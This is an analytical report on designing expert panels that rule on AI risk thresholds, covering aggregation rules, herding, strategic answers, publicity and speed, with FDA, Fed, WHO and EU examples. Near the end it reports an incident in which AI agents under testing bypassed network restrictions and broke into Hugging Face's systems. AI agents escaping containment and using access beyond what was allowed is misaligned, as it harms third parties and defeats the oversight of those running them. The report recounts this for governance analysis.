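Probability explains part of the result. If each member of a panel of nine has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all nine has a 96 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁹), compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one member knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Across all the groups, a candidate who started with majority support won 30 times out of 31, so the discussion hardly ever corrected a mistaken first impression.

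Later experiments have mostly confirmed this. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. Larger groups talked for longer but spent more of that time on what everybody already knew. These experiments arrange the evidence so that first impressions are wrong, and they show that discussion often fails to correct them. They provide little evidence of how often first impressions are wrong on real panels, though it is presumably less often than in the experiments.

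Sharing every fact may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then a written discussion containing all the information. Most still failed to pick the best candidate, apparently because they judged each new fact by whether it supported the choice they had already made.

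Disagreement helps, though the evidence is mixed. Stasser and Titus expected groups with split first preferences to do better, but those groups didn't. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members disagreed beforehand made better decisions, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively, and that a single dissenter helped about as much as a full range of views. The nine experts start with plenty of disagreement, but if only expert I has read a revealing test log, the panel shouldn't rely on conversation to bring it out. Before anyone gives an estimate, the facilitator could ask each member in writing what they know that the others may not.

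### Voting in turn

Economists call it herding when people vote with those who went before them, against their own evidence, and it can be rational. Suppose nine experts vote one after another, yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and each expert has separate evidence that points the right way 70 per cent of the time. If the first two vote yes, the third should vote yes too, whatever their own evidence shows, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's vote and is in the same position, as is everyone after.

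The first two experts to vote agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the panel then votes 9 to 0. About one in six of those unanimous rulings is wrong. If experts follow their own evidence whenever the earlier votes are tied, the panel's majority is right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when everyone votes at once. Voting in turn therefore makes the panel slightly less accurate but makes it look much more certain than it should, since nine people voting at once would be unanimous only 4 per cent of the time.

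The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and medical devices may be sold, has in effect compared voting in turn with voting simultaneously. It takes its hardest cases to committees of outside experts, who vote on questions such as whether a drug is effective. Until August 2007, members announced their votes and reasons one at a time. Since then, they have voted simultaneously by pressing buttons, and each has explained their vote after the count. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2015) argues that people had underestimated the effect of oral voting and of abolishing it. Votes are still made public afterwards, which an early draft, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA’s Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010), links to the strength of the suspicion that experts collude with drug companies.

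The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 to 26 per cent, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which covers 1,091 questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. After allowing for differences between the meetings, the estimated fall was from 45 to 32 per cent.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the same reform to estimate how much of the earlier agreement was due to herding. About half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but only 9 per cent of sequential votes were herd votes. The second figure can be lower because panellists who are willing to herd have no need to when the earlier votes match their own assessment.

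*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers another explanation, that the reform changed the discussion before the vote. Members who can watch their colleagues vote have less reason to question them beforehand. After the switch, members put more questions to each other and shared the talking time more equally. The discussions also ranged more widely, judging by how far apart in meaning the words in the transcripts were. This wider range accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity. The rest was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the herding that Newham and Midjord found.

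The committees' advice may also have improved. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of the 70 recommended under the old system later left the market over safety or efficacy, compared with 5 of the 145 recommended under the new one. Eleven withdrawals are too few to rule out chance. There was a clearer fall in new boxed warnings, the agency's strongest, from 14 of 43 drugs to 6 of 68. But the older drugs had been on sale longer, so problems had more time to appear. Every committee also switched on the same day, which leaves no unreformed committee for comparison.

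Simultaneous voting doesn't change who speaks first. On the FDA's panel for heart and circulation devices, seating determined the order in which members spoke. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that later speakers were more likely to end up in the minority, even in meetings where everyone voted at once. Members who were following others would have joined the majority, so this looks more like early speakers persuading others. The study covered only split votes, so it would have missed any panel whose members followed one another to a unanimous vote. Drawing the speaking order by lot would stop the same people from having the early speaker's advantage every time, though it wouldn't remove the advantage itself.

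### FDA committees in 2026

The FDA nearly gave up these votes on individual drugs. In September 2025 its head of drug evaluation, George Tidmarsh, said of the panels, "I don't think they're needed", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He resigned that November. The agency held fewer meetings in 2025 and went against its committees' votes more often, as BioSpace reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

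The FDA's advisory committees resumed voting on products on 1 May 2026 after a nine-month gap, and by then the agency's leadership was changing. On 29 July a committee voted 9 to 3 that Capricor, a biotechnology company, had not shown substantial evidence that its treatment for a muscle-wasting disease worked (Fidler 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). Another committee voted 8 to 6, with one abstention, to let pharmacies prepare two disputed peptides, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. In September the FDA (2026) called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for new members. How long this support lasts may depend on who runs the agency, which is about to get another acting commissioner.

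### Answers given for effect

A panel member who wants a particular ruling can submit a number chosen to produce it. This is hard to study because nobody else can see what an expert believes. Winter sports give some of the clearest evidence, since several judges score the same performance. Eric Zitzewitz, in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), found that judges favoured athletes from their own countries and seemed to vary this favouritism with the stakes and how closely they were watched. Ski-jumping judges tended to offset their colleagues' bias, while figure-skating judges appeared to trade votes. More biased judges were more likely to reach the Olympics in figure skating, where national federations chose the judges, but less likely in ski jumping, where a central body chose them.

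Financial ties are a less reliable sign of bias than one might expect. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that FDA advisers with a financial conflict, as the agency narrowly defines it, were slightly more likely to vote for approval. Under a broader definition, advisers with a conflict were less likely to do so, and their level of expertise mattered more. A convener who discounts everyone with industry ties could therefore be correcting in the wrong direction. Some ties are also easy to overlook. Millman (2026), in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees*, describes a study that found the committees' patient and consumer representatives were often connected to groups that drug companies fund.

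An expert can distort an estimate without a corrupt motive. Someone who thinks a risk threshold of 20 per cent is far too low might believe the risk is 30 per cent but report 15. This overrides a value judgment that belonged to whoever set the threshold, and it will appear in the record only as a difference of opinion about the model.

### How far one false answer moves the nine

The table shows, for the nine experts and a bar of 20 per cent, who could reverse each ruling alone by changing one answer.

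| Rule | Honest result | Who could reverse it alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.1 per cent, halt | H or I | H says 20 instead of 60; mean falls to 19.7 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15.9 per cent, no halt | Any of the nine | A says 20 instead of 2; result rises to 20.03 |
| Median | 10 per cent, no halt | Nobody | One change can move it only between 10 and 15 |
| Majority vote | 6 to 3 against a halt | Nobody | One switch makes it 5 to 4 |
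| One-third vote | 3 votes, halt | G, H or I | G votes no |
| Classical model (0.6 on D, 0.4 on H) | 30 per cent, halt | H | H says 30 instead of 60; pool falls to 18 |

The mean is much easier to push up than down when most honest answers are low. A alone could raise it by almost 11 points by saying 100, while D, E and F could lower it only to 20.2 even if all three said zero. A panel that compares its members' average estimate with a low threshold should therefore worry more about members overstating the risk than understating it.

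The median's resistance to extreme answers is an old argument for using it. Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, objected in 1907 that an average gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". If each member simply wants the panel's figure to be as close as possible to their own, nobody gains by lying under the median. F, at 15 per cent, would like a figure above 10, but answering 100 would not move the median. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, for members with such preferences, the only rules that treat everyone alike and under which nobody gains by lying are medians, including those that add some fixed numbers to the members' answers.

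This protection has a price, which is easiest to see in the compromise that many sports use, dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging. Without A's 2 and I's 80, the panel's mean is 19.3 per cent and the halt disappears. That is a good result if I was exaggerating and a bad one if I was the only member who had read the test log. No formula can tell the two apart from the numbers, so a panel that uses a median needs some other way to hear from a well-informed minority. (Zitzewitz concluded that both ski jumping and figure skating discarded too many extreme scores.)

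The classical model offers less protection against strategic answers than its scoring suggests. The analyst can grade experts on the calibration questions, where honest answers tend to score better, but not on the trigger. H can answer the 20 calibration questions honestly, earn a weight of 0.4 and then misreport the estimate for the trigger. The weights are so concentrated that seven of the nine experts can't affect the ruling, and even D couldn't prevent the halt by saying zero. With weights of 0.86 on D and 0.14 on H, the combined estimate is 17 per cent and there is no halt, but D could cause one by saying 14 per cent instead of 10, a change too small for anyone to notice.

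In a Delphi, a member can change the verdict by lying in the first round and telling the truth in the second. Suppose the organiser circulates the mean, the other members move halfway towards it and the final median decides. With honest answers, that median is 17.1 per cent and training continues. G, who believes 30 per cent and wants a halt, instead says 100 in the first round, which raises the circulated mean from 24.1 to 31.9. G then returns to 30, but the others have moved far enough to put the final median at 20.9. The panel orders a halt, even though no one lied in the final round. If the organiser had circulated the median instead, G's false answer would have had no effect.

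### Who gains the influence

Negotiated consensus does the least to limit dominant members. It rewards holdouts and lets senior members wear the others down. It also favours the drafter, because others must object to a sentence to change it, and most people limit how many objections they raise. Having two members with opposing views write the first draft together would help, though it would take longer.

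A simultaneous vote removes the advantage of voting early and makes exaggeration pointless, since a member can't vote more strongly than yes. Members can still influence one another beforehand, much of it through the chair, who calls on speakers. Whoever picks the members has even more power. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* reported that shortly before the Capricor meeting, the committee had only four standing members and the agency had until two days before the meeting to name the rest. Twelve people voted, so most of them were presumably chosen for that meeting. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), GAO, Congress's auditor, asks the agency to be more open about how it decides which conflicts of interest matter.

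Of these methods, Delphi best limits the influence of high-status members, because answers are anonymous. But the facilitator gains much of that influence by choosing the feedback and summarising the reasons. In Cooke's model, whoever picks the calibration questions gains it.

Giving influence to an organiser is still an improvement, provided the organiser has to commit before seeing any estimates. A facilitator can publish the feedback rule in advance and an analyst can fix the calibration questions, but nobody can specify in advance how much the panel will defer to its most eminent member. The organiser's remaining discretion is mostly in summarising reasons. The simplest safeguard is to circulate each member's own words anonymously, so that a fact known to one expert reaches the other eight intact.

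## What publication does to experts' judgment

Several of the safeguards proposed for the earlier procedures involve publication. But experts may answer differently if they know outsiders will read their answers, and whether this makes the answers better or worse depends partly on what the panel publishes.

### Evidence, reasoning, answers and names

A panel can publish its evidence (the test results and logs its members read) and its reasoning (the argument from that evidence to the ruling). Separately, it can publish each member's vote or estimate, with or without the member's name. The panel of nine could list its estimates in order of size, from 2 to 80 per cent, without revealing that H gave the 60. The UN's AI panel, by contrast, names its forty members but describes their findings only as a broad consensus.

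Publishing a panel's evidence lets other specialists repeat its analysis, and publishing its reasoning lets them look for gaps. The members' individual answers show whether the ruling depended on one or two people. Their names let readers look for conflicts of interest and, over several rulings, see whose judgment holds up.

A full transcript reveals most of this at once, along with every half-formed thought that a member voiced and then dropped.

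### Two predictions about publicity

Economists use "career concerns" to mean people's wish to look competent to those who may later hire or promote them. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, draw two opposing predictions from earlier work on career concerns. One is a discipline effect, in which committee members prepare more when outsiders can see more of what they do, because preparation then does more for their reputations.

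The other is that members will distort what they say. Those who are unsure of their ability have a reason to agree with their colleagues, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with everyone else. Those who are confident may take an unusual position to seem clever. On the panel of nine, the first kind of member might lower an estimate of 30 per cent to 15, and the second might raise it to 60. Either could change the ruling, even though neither member's real opinion had changed.

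### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The closest thing to an experiment on a real panel comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chair Alan Greenspan disclosed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

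The disclosure surprised nearly everyone, so Hansen and colleagues could compare how the same 19 people talked before and after it in meetings from 1989 to 1997. They used software to sort the words into topics and analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, mostly from prepared remarks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

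In the policy discussion after the change, members on average spoke about 30 per cent more words and cited 45 per cent more numbers, but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. They seem to have started reading out speeches instead of talking to each other.

Other things changed in those years too, including the economy and the way the Fed edited its transcripts. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans, on the theory that newcomers have more to prove. The figures below are shifts in a newcomer's behaviour relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the change.

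| Part of the meeting | Relative change among newcomers |
|---|---|
| State of the economy | 48 per cent more numbers; a wider range of topics |
| Policy | 34 per cent fewer statements; 52 per cent fewer questions; a narrower range of topics |

The first row fits the discipline effect and the second fits conformity. Judging by the topics they discussed, newcomers also became about 3.5 per cent more likely to go along with Greenspan's proposal.

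The fall in questions and statements is probably the most solid of these results. When Hansen and colleagues pretended that the change had happened in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the first part of the meeting appeared to rise by almost as much, though that rise was not statistically significant. The finding about going along with Greenspan lost its significance when the software used 70 topics instead of 40.

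To compare discipline with conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence by how well the topics they raised predicted what others talked about later. Newcomers' influence rose, including their influence on Greenspan, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a newcomer who had learned to talk about whatever interested Greenspan would also appear to influence his topics at the next meeting. That objection can't explain the whole result, since newcomers' prepared remarks became less like their colleagues' and still gained influence within the same meeting. But it does apply to the gains across meetings, which were the largest. Hansen and colleagues don't claim that interest-rate decisions got better.

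Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied the same event and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, studied 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. The rate at which governors disagreed with the chair fell by about ten percentage points from 29 per cent, more than twice the fall among regional presidents. Yet they estimate, using a model, that publicity made recommendations more accurate overall, although recommendations in booms were more accurate under secrecy. Their explanation is that members known to lean towards high or low rates moderated that leaning to look like unbiased experts.

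That would help a panel where some members are habitual alarmists and others habitual sceptics. But nobody can observe the right interest rate, so the model estimates it from economic forecasts and the recommendations, and "accurate" means agreement with that estimate. Iaryczower and colleagues also found signs that members tailored their advice to an audience. After 1993, regional presidents' recommendations followed unemployment in their own districts more closely, and the model suggests this made them less accurate.

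Publication may also have moved some of the debate outside the meetings. Calomiris (2020) argues that governors negotiate embarrassing disagreements beforehand instead of voting against each other. Governors cast 208 formal dissents between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them after 1993. Publishing transcripts can't fully explain the drop, since the Fed was already publishing its formal votes.

### What carries over to scientists

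The Fed's experience is of limited use to an AI panel because Fed members had always known that their votes would be made public under their names. The 1993 change made their discussions public too, so the studies provide little evidence about what happens when a panel that used to vote in secret starts to publish names.

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested that step in a laboratory. Committees of two voted on whether to change the status quo, and a change needed both votes. Some members knew the right answer and others had only a hint. Members earned more if an observer thought they probably knew the answer.

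In theory, full publicity hurts such a committee. Members who know the answer never switch, so switching after the discussion reveals that a member did not know. Uninformed members therefore stick to their first answer even when their partner has persuaded them. Suppose half of all members know the answer and the rest have a hint that is right 60 per cent of the time. In secret, the committee errs 10 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. In public, it errs only 4 per cent of the time when the status quo is correct, but 36 per cent of the time when change is correct. Publicity nearly triples the expected harm if the change is a halt in training, both answers are equally likely and a missed halt is four times as bad as a needless one.

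In the experiment, committees did make more errors in public than in secret. Fehrler and Hughes also tested publishing the votes while keeping the discussion private. Theory predicted that this would do no damage, but error rates were close to those under full publicity. The setting exaggerates the problem, since members cared only about their reputations and earned nothing for a correct decision. Still, the result suggests that named votes may cause much of the harm that people attribute to published transcripts.

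Scientists differ from central bankers in ways that could make them more or less likely to conform when their judgments are published. A professor with a permanent post has less to prove than a new regional president, but may depend on an AI company for research funding or access to models. Central bankers can prepare by gathering more data, while members of an AI panel may have only the file. Outsiders can also compare what a central banker said with what the economy did within five years. A panel's ruling on a trigger may never be tested this way, in which case its members can build a reputation only by looking sensible to colleagues, which makes it safer to conform.

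Hansen and colleagues favour the Bank of England's compromise. Its rate-setters debate freely on the first day and read prepared statements on the second, and the bank has agreed to publish only the second day's transcript, eight years later. An AI risk panel that follows the IDEA protocol could similarly keep its discussion closed but publish the private estimates from before and after it, with written reasons. It should probably omit the names, because if readers can see that panellist D moved from 10 to 25 per cent, D has the same reason not to move as the uninformed members in the laboratory.

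### Nine to six at the World Health Organization

In July 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) had to decide whether the outbreak of monkeypox, now called mpox, was a "public health emergency of international concern", a question much like whether an AI risk threshold has been crossed. An emergency committee of outside experts advised the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who was responsible for the ruling.

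At its first meeting, in June, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. Tedros said it had done so "by consensus", though three of the 14 members who gave a view thought there was an emergency. By the second meeting, on 21 July, reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 14,000, and the committee could not agree. Tedros declared an emergency two days later.

The committee's vote count became public only because a journalist asked for it. In the WHO (2022) transcript of the press conference, Tedros says that nine members opposed a declaration and six favoured it. Fortune (2022) reversed the figures, so the ruling appeared to follow the majority when it had gone against it. Readers could not have caught the mistake from the committee's written report, which WHO (2022) released the same day, because it contains no count. A panel willing to disclose its tally should print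 it in the ruling.

Tedros said that he had acted as a "tie-breaker", and a senior colleague said that Tedros was not going against the committee, since it had reached no consensus. Without the count, a reader might picture an even split, but 60 per cent of the members who took part opposed the declaration. Tedros had a point about procedure, though, when he insisted that the count was a way to sense where members stood and not a vote.

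The written report explains the members' reasons more fully. Supporters of a declaration argued that the outbreak met all three parts of the legal definition. Opponents pointed out that the disease seemed mild and that most cases were in one group, men who have sex with men, whom health services could reach directly. They also feared that a declaration would stigmatise those men and create unnecessary demand for vaccines. These last two arguments are about the harm a declaration might do, not about whether the outbreak met the definition. Some of the nine may have thought that it did and still advised against a declaration. The report doesn't show who made each argument or how many members agreed with it, so outsiders can't tell how many of the nine, if any, held that view.

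The disclosure's effect on trust in the ruling is hard to determine. EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022), which reproduces a report from the magazine *Science*, says that no director-general had declared such an emergency without the committee's endorsement since the system began in 2005. It quotes Clare Wenham, a specialist in global health, calling the decision "unprecedented". Her comment shows surprise on the day, but is poor evidence of whether governments or the public trusted the WHO less afterwards. Even if a fall in trust were measured, it would be hard to attribute to the disclosure, because Tedros overrode the majority and revealed the split at the same press conference.

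### What an outsider can check

The four procedures leave different records behind.

| Procedure | What the panel can release | What an outsider still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated consensus | The agreed text and a list of members | How far each member agreed with it |
| Majority vote with published dissents | The tally, the names and both sides' reasons | How close each member was to the bar |
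| Delphi | Every answer from every round, under code numbers | Whose interests lie behind an answer |
| Classical model | Every answer, including those to the calibration questions, under code numbers | Whose interests lie behind an answer |

The last two allow the most arithmetic. With the coded answers, anyone can check whether the choice of formula or weights decided the ruling.

But the codes also hide conflicts of interest, which could matter just as much. Suppose H advises a rival of the company whose model is under review. Without H, the panel's mean falls from 24.1 to 19.6 per cent, just under the 20 per cent threshold for a halt. A reader who knew only that "Expert 8" had answered 60 per cent would have no reason to recalculate the mean without that answer. The panel could print each member's interests beside the code, though on a panel of nine, "adviser to a rival developer" may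 be enough to identify someone. A better solution is for an auditor to hold the key to the codes and report whether the ruling would change without the members who have a conflict.

If members keep the same code from one ruling to the next, outsiders can also judge them over time. They would soon notice if Expert 9 gave an estimate of 80 per cent for every new model. But a long record makes people easier to identify, particularly if they write distinctively or are the panel's only virologist. A secret ballot can also fail to hide individual votes, since a count of 9 to 0 shows how everybody voted.

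Dissents are different because the author's name helps make them persuasive. A claim that the tests missed something is harder to ignore when it is signed by someone who designs such tests, and readers can check whether that person has been right before. The State Department's dissent on Iraq had this advantage because readers knew which agency had written it. So a panel could keep its estimates anonymous and still let any member sign a dissent. However, the members who signed would tend to be those with secure jobs, and the Fed's experience suggests that newcomers would stay quiet.

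### Secrets and retaliation

An AI panel often can't publish its evidence. Test logs may expose a company's private training methods, and a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help the next person to try. Estimates are much safer to release. A figure of 80 per cent doesn't explain how to make a weapon, although a ruling that a model has crossed a weapons trigger does show criminals which model to try.

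Redaction can make low risk estimates look better supported than high ones. A panel member who thinks a model is harmless can usually explain why in public, because a list of dangerous-capability tests that the model failed contains little sensitive information, but a member who thinks it is dangerous may be relying on details that the panel has to remove. If six members gave low estimates and one gave a high estimate, readers could then see well-argued cases for the six low estimates while the reasons for the high one were redacted.

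One remedy is for panel members to say how much the secret evidence changed their estimates. If a member would have put the chance that a model has crossed the trigger at 15 per cent without the test log, and puts it at 80 per cent with the log, she must think the log is about 23 times as likely to come from a model that has crossed the trigger as from one that hasn't. She can publish that ratio without describing the log, and a few reviewers with access to the full file can judge whether it is reasonable. The developer shouldn't decide what the panel removes from the public version, since it has an interest in how that version reads.

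Members may also need protection from the people their ruling affects. A halt could cost a developer a lot of money, and that developer may employ a member's former students or fund a member's laboratory. Secret answers protect members as secret ballots protect voters, because a company that can't find out how a member answered can't reliably punish or pay for the answer. The FDA's public votes reflect the opposite worry, about collusion.

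Keeping members' answers secret works best against a specific threat or bribe, because whoever is behind it can't check whether the member complied. It does little about a member who has spent ten years on friendly terms with a company and sincerely believes what it says. To spot that kind of influence, outsiders need the member's name and declared interests, which the panel can publish without revealing the member's answer.

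## How fast each procedure can rule

A panel's default applies while its members deliberate, so a delay has the same effect as a temporary ruling for the default. If the default lets training continue, three months of careful deliberation allow three more months of training. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

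Reaching a ruling takes five steps. The organiser convenes the panel by choosing members and checking for conflicts of interest, briefs them by gathering and explaining the evidence, elicits their opinions, reconciles these into one answer and publishes it. The choice of procedure greatly affects how long eliciting and reconciling take, but has very little effect on convening and briefing, where recent AI panels seem to have spent most of their time.

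### The step that each procedure lengthens

Negotiated consensus lengthens the reconciling step, and nobody can predict by how much, since a member who prefers the default can simply keep objecting.

A panel can vote in minutes, but publishing the ruling takes longer because dissenters need perhaps a week to write out their reasons. The panel could announce the ruling first and add the dissents later, but many readers would then make up their minds before seeing the objections.

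Delphi questions its experts in several rounds, and each round lasts until the slowest member answers. Suppose each of nine experts has an 80 per cent chance of replying within a week. The chance that all nine reply in time is then only 13 per cent (0.8⁹), and the chance that they do so in three consecutive rounds is about 1 in 400. Otherwise the organiser must wait, send reminders or continue without the missing replies. Holding every round in a single meeting avoids these delays, and the IDEA protocol suits such a meeting because its members talk between rounds anyway.

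In the classical model, a computer combines the experts' judgments in less than a second. Preparation takes longer, because the analyst has to write perhaps 20 calibration questions, make sure that the experts can't look up the answers, and test each expert. But none of these questions has to concern the AI model under review, so the analyst can finish this work before that model exists.

### From two days to seven years

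A typical three-round Delphi takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which cites a 2009 guide by Gordon. The three rounds of the survey of 272 experts on AI risks ran from September to November, which fits this estimate.

The slowest expert studies take years mainly because they cover so many questions. For NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 assessment of accident risks at five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. The IPCC's sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, covered a whole science and also needed governments' approval. A panel on a capability trigger may need to estimate only one number, so it should be far quicker.

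At the other extreme, the World Health Organization declared mpox an emergency two days after its committee's second meeting. It forms such committees from an existing roster of experts, so it doesn't have to start recruiting when an outbreak begins. The director-general could also rule without waiting for the committee to agree.

| Process | What it produced | Time |
|---|---|---|
| WHO committee on mpox, second meeting | Advice, then a ruling by the director-general | 2 days |
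| EU panel, after its special meeting | Questions for two AI companies | At most 45 days |
| UN panel, after an AI incident became public | A brief without a ruling | 62 days |
| Typical three-round Delphi | Group estimates | 3 to 4 months |
| EU panel, from call to appointment | A panel of 60 members | 350 days |
| NUREG-1150 | Estimates of hundreds of quantities | Several years |
| IPCC's sixth assessment | A full set of reports | More than 7 years |

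AI changes a good deal over some of these periods. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the UN panel's preliminary report found that the length of software task AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by between 41 and 83 per cent during a Delphi that takes three and a half months.

### A panel scored before the crisis

Cooke's classical model seems to be the slowest of the four procedures to set up, but scientists have used it during a volcanic eruption. The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, began erupting in July 1995. Willy Aspinall, a British specialist in volcanic risk, applied the model to the scientists advising the island's authorities and described the approach in *A Route to More Tractable Expert Advice* (2010).

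Aspinall weighted the scientists by their scores on calibration questions and could then reuse those weights. When the volcano's behaviour changed, the scientists only had to answer the new question, and their weighted answers could be combined by calculation instead of negotiation. From 1997 a panel of scientists reassessed the risks at regular intervals for well over a decade. Because the same people took part, they already knew the volcano and the method and needed less briefing.

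An AI panel could copy this arrangement, but the analyst would have to retest the members every few months, preferably when no ruling was pending, because AI models change so quickly. Volcanologists were dealing with the same volcano throughout, and they could often see within months whether a forecast had been right.

### Sixty-two days for a brief

The UN panel's first response to a particular event gives some idea of how long the briefing step takes. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, is dated 21 July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report after completing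 its review but had given no date.

Outside investigators soon gained access to OpenAI, where two METR staff and a contractor worked for a total of six days. Pacifici (2026) relayed METR's summary of the findings on 30 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The UN panel released its brief on 21 September (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, 2026), 62 days after the OECD's entry but only 22 days after METR's summary appeared. The panel had no investigators of its own, so it probably spent longer waiting for evidence than agreeing on what the evidence meant.

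The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also saved time by leaving things out of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations, according to its web page. The panel issued it as an "advance unedited version", to be updated later. That is a sensible way to publish an assessment, but a halt is harder to revise once it has taken effect. A panel ruling on a halt could publish the ruling and its members' estimates at once and expand on the reasons later.

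The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is supplemented by short updates between full editions. The second, in November 2025, covered changes in safeguards and risk management since January. Such updates can also save a panel time by keeping its members informed between rulings, so that a briefing need cover only what is new.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticized the UN panel's quick brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the panel had chosen this incident, and objected that it treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model instead of corporate oversight. They also thought the brief read too much into the agents' written reasoning, as if it recorded the thoughts of humanlike minds. These criticisms would apply to a slower brief too, but a panel in a hurry has little choice but to rely on whoever has already investigated,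 and it may adopt their description of the event along with their facts.

### Forty-five days for some questions

The EU's panel took much longer to convene. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) opened the search on 16 June 2025, and the members took office on 1 June 2026. Recruitment therefore took up most of the year before the panel could begin discussions. It included limits on how many members could come from one country and a check of their interests.

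According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. The meeting came 80 days after the Hugging Face breach became public. Five days after the meeting, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Changing how the panel combines opinions would not settle that legal question any sooner.

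By its next meeting, on 23 November, the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information. According to the European Commission, the AI Office asked the companies for every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. The panel's contribution took at most 45 days, but the Commission doesn't give its exact date. At the November meeting, members were still deciding the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

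Some people serve in several of these efforts. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, also sits on the EU panel. Members who already know a case need less briefing, but if both panels reached the same conclusion, the overlap would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appeared.

### A budget of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A panel that ruled within this wait could stop the new model from speeding up its successor's development, although Amodei wasn't proposing a timetable for expert panels.

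METR needed 77 days to gather and weigh evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic. If a panel started only after an investigation that long, it would have 13 of the 90 days left, and a 60-day wait would already have ended. Thirteen days are enough for a simultaneous vote with short dissents, two rounds of estimates in one meeting, or the classical model if the analyst has already scored the members. They are too few for a three-round Delphi by email or for the IPCC's two reviews, which alone take 98 days. Starting the investigation during training would save more time than any change of procedure.

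A panel can also rule twice, first on a temporary pause and then on a halt. The formula for the bar, N / (N + M), applies to the pause too, with N and M now measuring the harm each error does during the pause. Suppose that a needless one-month pause does a twentieth as much harm as a needless halt, and that a month of unprotected training does a tenth as much harm as a missed halt. If a missed halt is four times as bad as a needless one, the bar for the pause is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4), or about 11 per cent. The nine experts' mean of 24.1 per cent and their geometric mean of odds, 15.9 per cent, both exceed that, so either would justify pausing while the panel continued its work. Their median of 10 per cent would not. The bar depends on how quickly harm is assumed to build up, so the panel should settle that assumption in advance.

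### Panels of language models

Language models could answer in minutes. In Lorenz and Fritz's test, one model simulates several experts, each with a different invented background. Each simulated expert gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons, and another copy of the model then mediates Delphi rounds among them. An analyst doesn't have to recruit experts or remind them to reply, and can rerun the exercise when new evidence arrives.

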